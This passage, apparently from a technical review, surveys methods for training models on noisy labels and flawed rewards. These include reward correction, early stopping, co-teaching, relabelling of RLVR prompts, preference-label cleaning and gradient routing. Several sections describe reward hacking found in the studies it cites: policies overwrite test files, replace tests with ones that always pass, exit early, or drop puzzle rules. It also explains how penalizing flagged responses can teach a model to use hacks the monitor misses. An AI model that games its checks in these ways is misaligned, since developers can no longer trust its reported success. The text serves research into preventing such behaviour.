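The averages are exactly right, but on problems with a wrong reference, wrong responses still earn more than correct ones. The difference between a pass and a fail is now 2.86 instead of 1, so the correction strengthens the push towards the wrong reference as much as the push towards correct answers elsewhere. If the policy learns to treat prompts separately, it will learn the same mistakes as before. To prevent this, the correction would have to reverse the rewards on the mislabelled problems, but a developer who knew which problems those were could fix or remove them instead.

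Estimating a separate error rate for each prompt is also impractical. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, when J is 0.7, about 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong checked responses are enough to estimate it to within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence. They use one pair of error rates for all prompts and leave finer estimates to future work.

The error rates also depend on the policy. Yang and colleagues emphasize that a wrong reference answer can cause false positives only if the policy produces that answer. The same dataset can therefore have different error rates for a small model and a large one. Graders without reference answers can also become less reliable as policies improve. One that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 68% of wrong responses at first, but only 17% when a stronger model wrote them. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems,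 compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A correction based on a small model's responses could thus be badly wrong for a larger one.

Exploitable errors are another problem, because the correction gives a response that overwrites the test file the same reward as any other passing response. Gupta and Joshi note that neither Cai and colleagues nor El Mansouri and colleagues tested their methods on such errors.

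### Tests at different model sizes

El Mansouri and colleagues provide the only comparison of these methods at two sizes from one family with the same error rates. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B with Dr. GRPO on a harder set of mathematics problems, and flipped each response's grade at random:

| Wrong answers passed / correct answers failed | Model | Clean reward | No correction | With correction |
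|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 39.7% | 43.3% |
| 10% / 20% | Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 39.5% | 45.2% |
| 30% / 40% | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| 30% / 40% | Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

Without correction, the larger model lost more accuracy than the smaller one, 12.8 points against 9.2 at the lower error rates and 27.4 against 14.7 at the higher ones. The correction recovered 44% of the larger model's loss and 39% of the smaller one's at the lower error rates, but 25% and 33% at the higher ones, so neither size consistently recovered a larger share of its loss.

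The larger model lost more, but this is not evidence of absorption because the errors were resampled. The figures also have no error bars, and Llama-3.2-3B lost less than 2 points under the same conditions. Part of the loss may come from the training setup, which left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring clipping in a short test raised accuracy under noisy reward by about 6 points.

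None of the studies discussed here includes a comparable test of robust losses on language models, but the formula for generalized cross-entropy suggests what to expect. Suppose a small model gives a wrong answer in its fine-tuning data a probability of 10%, and a larger model gives it 0.1%. With q = 0.7, the gradient from the wrong answer is 20% of its size under ordinary cross-entropy for the small model but only 0.8% for the larger one, so the loss would protect the larger model more. If the wrong answer is instead a common human misconception that the larger model has learned to predict well, the larger model may give it the higher probability, and the loss would protect the larger model less.

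## Early stopping, filtering and reweighting

A robust loss or a reward correction applies the same formula to every item. Developers can instead try to limit the influence of particular wrong labels by ending training before the model learns them, leaving out items that look mislabeled, or giving those items less weight. Each method needs some sign of which labels are wrong, usually how the model responds to a label during training.

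### Why networks often fit correct labels first

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true category even for many of the mislabelled pictures, but it later memorized the wrong labels.

The gradient of cross-entropy explains this order, because each label contributes a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is its predicted probability. At the start, the predictions are similar for all pictures, so every label contributes about equally and the correct labels dominate because they are the majority. Once the network has learned the main patterns, it gives the wrong labels low probability, so they contribute the largest gradients.

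Suppose 20 of 100 pictures from two categories have the wrong label. When the network gives each category a probability of 50%, the correct labels push it towards the true categories with a total strength of 40, and the wrong labels push it the other way with a strength of 10. When it gives the true category 90%, the first total falls to 8 and the second rises to 18. A network that had to treat all pictures alike would settle at 80%, where the two totals are equal. A network with enough capacity can change its output for the mislabelled pictures separately, so it memorizes their wrong labels. Liu and colleagues proved that both stages occur even in a linear classifier, provided it has nearly as many input features as training examples.

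Their method, *early-learning regularization*, keeps a target for each picture, computed from the network's own past predictions. It adds a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × log(1 − agreement)

Agreement is the predicted probability of each category times its target probability, summed over the categories. The added term falls steeply as agreement approaches 1, so training favours predictions that match the earlier ones. Suppose the prediction and the target both give the true category 90%, and λ is 2. The added term then raises a correct label's push towards the true category from 0.10 to 0.90, and reduces a wrong label's push away from that category from 0.90 to 0.10.

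The method works only if the early predictions are mostly right. In modular arithmetic, networks briefly fitted the wrong labels before the correct ones when every training step used the whole dataset. The wrong labels' lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong. Liu and Lu found a similar order early in training on MNIST. An early checkpoint can therefore contain some of the errors.

### When stopping early gives the best network

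In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) trained 18-layer networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% of the labels wrong, repeating each setting ten times. With clean labels, test error fell throughout training, so stopping early had no benefit. When some labels were wrong, test error in the wider networks fell, rose and fell again.

In a network of the standard width, the second fall went lower than the first when 2.5% to 5% of labels were wrong. In a network about 1.4 times as wide, it went lower when 2.5% to 7.5% were wrong. In those cases, training to the end gave the best network. With 10% wrong labels, stopping at the first low point was better at both widths. The wider network may therefore tolerate slightly more noise before early stopping helps, but the difference is only one step in the noise levels tested.

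Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, explain the two low points. Networks learn some features of the data faster than others, and each feature has its own best time to stop. In linear regression, the error that one feature contributes after t steps is approximately

error = s(1 − r)^(2t) + v(1 − (1 − r)^t)²

where s is how much the feature matters, r is how fast the model learns it, and v is the label noise relative to the amount of data. The first term is what the model has yet to learn, which shrinks. The second is the noise it has fitted, which grows. Take the two features in Heckel and Yilmaz's own example, which matter equally (s = 2.25) but have learning speeds of 0.05 and about 0.0011. At two illustrative noise levels, the total error is:

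| Label noise v | First low point | Peak | Second low point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.06 (step 20) | 3.35 | 2.40 (step 814) |
| 3 | 3.48 (step 11) | 4.81 | 4.29 (step 497) |

With more noise, the first low point becomes the better one, as Stephenson and Lee found in real networks. A common rule is to end training once validation error has stopped improving for a few epochs, which would stop at the first low point in both rows. Heckel and Yilmaz recommend adjusting the learning rates of different parts of the network so that the low points coincide. This improved the results of early stopping in both convolutional networks they tested.

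### Stopping early without true labels

In Burns and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks, choosing each student's best checkpoint by its accuracy on true labels recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than choosing by held-out labels from the weak supervisor. On reward modelling the gain was about 5 points. Students much larger than their supervisor often began to get worse well before the end of the first pass through the data, while students closer in size usually kept improving. Larger students therefore had more to gain from stopping at the right time.

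A developer rarely has enough true labels to do this, because they are expensive or, for tasks beyond human ability, unavailable. Held-out labels from the same flawed source as the training labels are still useful if their errors are random, because random errors affect every checkpoint's score in much the same way. If the errors follow a pattern, a checkpoint that has learned the pattern scores higher for it. Held-out tasks with the same loophole as the training tasks would mislead a developer for the same reason.

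Burns and colleagues also tried a loss term that strengthens the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. This resembles early-learning regularization, but it relies on what the student learned in pretraining. On the language tasks, the term made small students slightly worse. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, it raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Few remedies show such a clear advantage for larger models, although the larger students also had far more pretraining compute.

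In reinforcement learning, early stopping depends on the policy learning general skills before it learns particular wrong answers. This happened in Yang and colleagues' experiment with half the reference answers wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an exception in experiments that replaced some of the reference answers, reaching 70% or more, with the model's own most common wrong answers. A Llama model's training reward on mathematics rose almost identically at every level of corruption, so it fitted wrong answers nearly as fast as correct ones. The paper attributes this to memorization. The model may also have found the wrong answers easy to produce because it had favoured them from the start. Either way, there would be no early period of mostly correct learning to exploit.

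### Selection by small loss

If networks fit correct labels first, then items with a high loss early in training are more likely to be mislabelled. *Co-teaching* uses this to choose what to train on:

1. Two networks receive the same batch of examples.
2. Each network ranks the examples by its own loss and selects those with the smallest losses, usually a share of about 1 − ε.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other selected.

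The exchange matters because a network that trained on its own selection would keep confirming its own mistakes. *DivideMix* also uses the examples that look wrong, but without their labels:

1. Two networks train briefly on all the labels.
2. For each network, the method fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses and treats examples under the lower curve as probably correct.
3. Each network trains on the division made from the other's losses. The networks' own predictions replace the suspicious labels.

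Liu and colleagues point out that selection favours easy examples. Easy examples produce small gradients, which slows learning, and they may not be varied enough for the network to do well on new images.

### Learned weights from a clean set

A small set of trusted labels provides a more direct test of whether an example helps. In 2018, Mengye Ren and colleagues proposed a method that recalculates the weights at every step:

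1. Take one batch of ordinary training examples and one batch of trusted examples.
2. Calculate how slightly more weight on each ordinary example would change the loss on the trusted batch after an update.
3. Give each example a weight in proportion to how much it would reduce that loss, or zero if it would increase it.
4. Scale the weights to add up to 1 and make the real update.

For plain gradient descent, the weight is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the trusted batch's gradient. If three examples have dot products of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, their weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

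The same calculation could weight RLVR prompts by comparing their policy gradients with those from trusted prompts, whose graders a person has checked. It should work best on wrong grades that push against the skills the trusted prompts teach. Loopholes are harder to catch. For example, an update that makes the model overwrite test files may neither help nor hurt on trusted tasks where those files are protected. The trusted set would need tasks where the model can overwrite the files but earns no reward for it, so that the trusted gradient pushes against overwriting.

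### Robust methods and network width

Xue and colleagues tested whether such methods remove the final ascent, the late rise in test loss as networks get wider. The rise remained with both DivideMix and early-learning regularization, and was sometimes more pronounced. With early-learning regularization, the rise appeared on the full CIFAR-10 data with only 40% wrong labels, although ordinary training had not produced it with less data and more noise.

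The methods may still help large networks. Suppose a method reduces the loss from 0.60 to 0.45 at a medium width and from 0.60 to 0.55 at a large one. The loss now rises with width, although both networks improved. Weight decay has the same effect, and Xue and colleagues regard robust methods as a stronger form of regularization. A developer who adopts one of these methods should test network sizes again, because the best size may have changed. Training only a random fraction of the weights further improved the results of both methods.

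### Filtering and relabelling RLVR prompts

Selection by small loss transfers badly to reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong reference answers that the model itself had produced. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.8 |
| GRPO | 35.5 |
| GRPO with small-loss selection | 18.1 |
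| GRPO with random selection | 34.8 |
| GRPO with relabelling | 41.9 |

Small-loss selection left the model worse than it was before training. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss often means that the responses to a prompt all passed or all failed, so the model learns nothing from them.

Selecting prompts by high reward can also fail because a model can get a higher reward from wrong references than from right ones, as Zhu and Kang found. Suppose a small model answers a problem with 17 in 40% of attempts and with the correct 12 in 16%, while a larger model answers 17 in 10% and 12 in 80%. A filter that drops prompts with an average reward below 0.3 would keep the wrong reference and drop the right one for the small model, and do the reverse for the larger model. The filter helps only if the model already tends to be right, so it should help larger models more on the same dataset.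 It would also fail for the larger model on problems that model finds hard.

The last row of the table shows a method that Yang and colleagues call online label refinement. After five passes, it replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has become steadily more frequent and has also been the most common over the whole run. More than 90% of the selected answers were correct. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version that also requires the new answer to outperform the existing reference by a set margin.

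Yang and colleagues tested relabelling at two sizes, with half the references wrong:

| Wrong references | Gain for Qwen3-4B-Base | Gain for Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ones the model can produce | 6.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Ones it is unlikely to produce | 8.8 points | 0.3 points |

The smaller model seems to benefit far more, but its gains depended heavily on one setting, the minimum rate at which the answer's frequency must rise. With the team's chosen value of 0.05, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.4 points on references it could produce. It lost 0.1 points with a value of 0.025 and gained only 1.3 with 0.075. The 8-billion-parameter model's small gains are similar to those last two results, so the table is weak evidence that relabelling helps small models more.

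### Finding wrong preference labels

For preference data, a developer can train several reward models, look for pairs where they agree that the rejected response is better, and then drop those pairs, give them less weight or swap their labels. Swapping is safe only when raters clearly prefer one response. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped at random. If 90% of raters would prefer response A, a label favouring B has been flipped 69% of the time. If only 60% would prefer A, it has been flipped 27% of the time and otherwise reflects a real minority view. Swapping all the labels that disagree with the majority would make raters look more unanimous than they are.

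Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, use the labels of similar responses to decide which labels to ignore. Their method, SelectiveRM, works with a label for each response, such as helpful or unhelpful, rather than with pairs. *Optimal transport* matches two sets of items so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here, one set is the labelled responses and the other is the reward model's predictions. The mismatch between two items is larger if the responses differ in meaning or if the label disagrees with the prediction. SelectiveRM has to match only part of the data, ideally the share with correct labels, so it leaves out labels that conflict with the predictions for similar responses.

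On a safety dataset with simulated label errors, the mean squared error was 0.089 with ordinary training, 0.082 with Co-teaching, 0.067 with a version of DivideMix and 0.057 with SelectiveRM. The team also compared models of different sizes on this dataset:

| Model | Ordinary training | SelectiveRM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.087 | 0.066 | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.083 | 0.061 | 26.5% |
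| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.078 | 0.056 | 28.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.090 | 0.068 | 24.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.088 | 0.062 | 29.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.080 | 0.059 | 26.3% |

For Qwen, the percentage reduction in error rises with model size because larger models start with a lower error. The absolute reduction is about 0.02 at every size. Llama shows no steady trend. The experiment could not show whether larger models memorize more wrong labels, because the team kept the language models frozen and trained only a small network on their outputs. It does show that the method works with features from models of many sizes.

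SelectiveRM assumes that wrong labels differ from the labels of similar responses. If raters consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, similar responses will be mislabelled in the same way, and the method will keep those labels.

### Gradient routing

Filtering can also teach a policy to hide its behaviour from the filter. For example, a monitor might detect overwritten test files but miss programs that exit before the tests run. If the developer discards or penalizes the responses the monitor flags, exiting early still earns reward, and training can make it more common.

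Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which parameters each response updates. They add two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete after training. Both are active while the model produces responses. Flagged responses update only the adapter they will delete, and other responses update both. They also train the adapter they keep alone on separate tasks, so that it learns to work without the other.

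In reinforcement learning, they tested this with Qwen3-8B on the Countdown puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues, after the same kind of fine-tuning on data with a few hacks. The monitor detected only one hack, which was replacing the tests with ones that always passed. When they penalized flagged responses, the model stopped replacing tests and instead, in about 26% of responses, removed the rule that each number be used once. With gradient routing, the model replaced tests in up to 38% of responses during training, but hacking of every kind fell almost to zero after they deleted the second adapter. The share of puzzles it solved was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When all responses updated both adapters, the model still hacked about 22% of the time after the deletion, so the routing mattered.

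Ward and colleagues suggest that one possible reason undetected hacks did not spread is that a model that already earns reward by replacing tests gains little from finding another trick. This would not explain their fine-tuning results with Qwen3-32B, where the training data were fixed. Half of the examples contained hacks, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When a prompt asked for hacks, the model trained with gradient routing hacked none of 99 new tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods had similarly low hacking rates. The team trained only one model per method.

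The team also trained a model with 135 million parameters on six simple tasks, where penalties and filtering again led to undetected hacks and gradient routing mostly avoided them. The three models had different tasks and monitors, so these results do not show how gradient routing's effectiveness changes with model size. Gradient routing can fail if the model comes to produce only hacks during training, because it then has no good responses to learn from. Useful skills can also end up in the adapter that is deleted, and a hack that differs greatly from the detected ones may remain in the one that is kept.

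### How large a trusted set must be

Early stopping by true labels and learned weights both need a trusted set, and a developer also needs one to find out whether a dataset has a problem at all. If a share ε of items is wrong, a random sample of n items contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − ε)^n

Estimating the share takes a much larger sample than finding one error. The table gives the number of items to check for 95% confidence:

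| True error share | To find at least one error | To estimate the share to within a fifth of its value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 860 |
| 1% | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 96,000 |

These figures assume that the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound items, a true error share of 1% will look like 3%.

Choosing a stopping point also requires many trusted tasks. Suppose two checkpoints differ in correctness on 10% of these tasks. With 300 tasks, the measured difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the developer could not reliably detect a true difference of 2 points. Doing so would take about 2,000 tasks.

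Loopholes can take more checking to find as datasets grow. If 250 of 100,000 tasks share a loophole, a developer has to check about 1,200 random tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If a larger model trains on a million tasks and 250 still have the loophole, the developer has to check about 12,000. Pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the larger model might not need more examples than the smaller one to learn to exploit the loophole.
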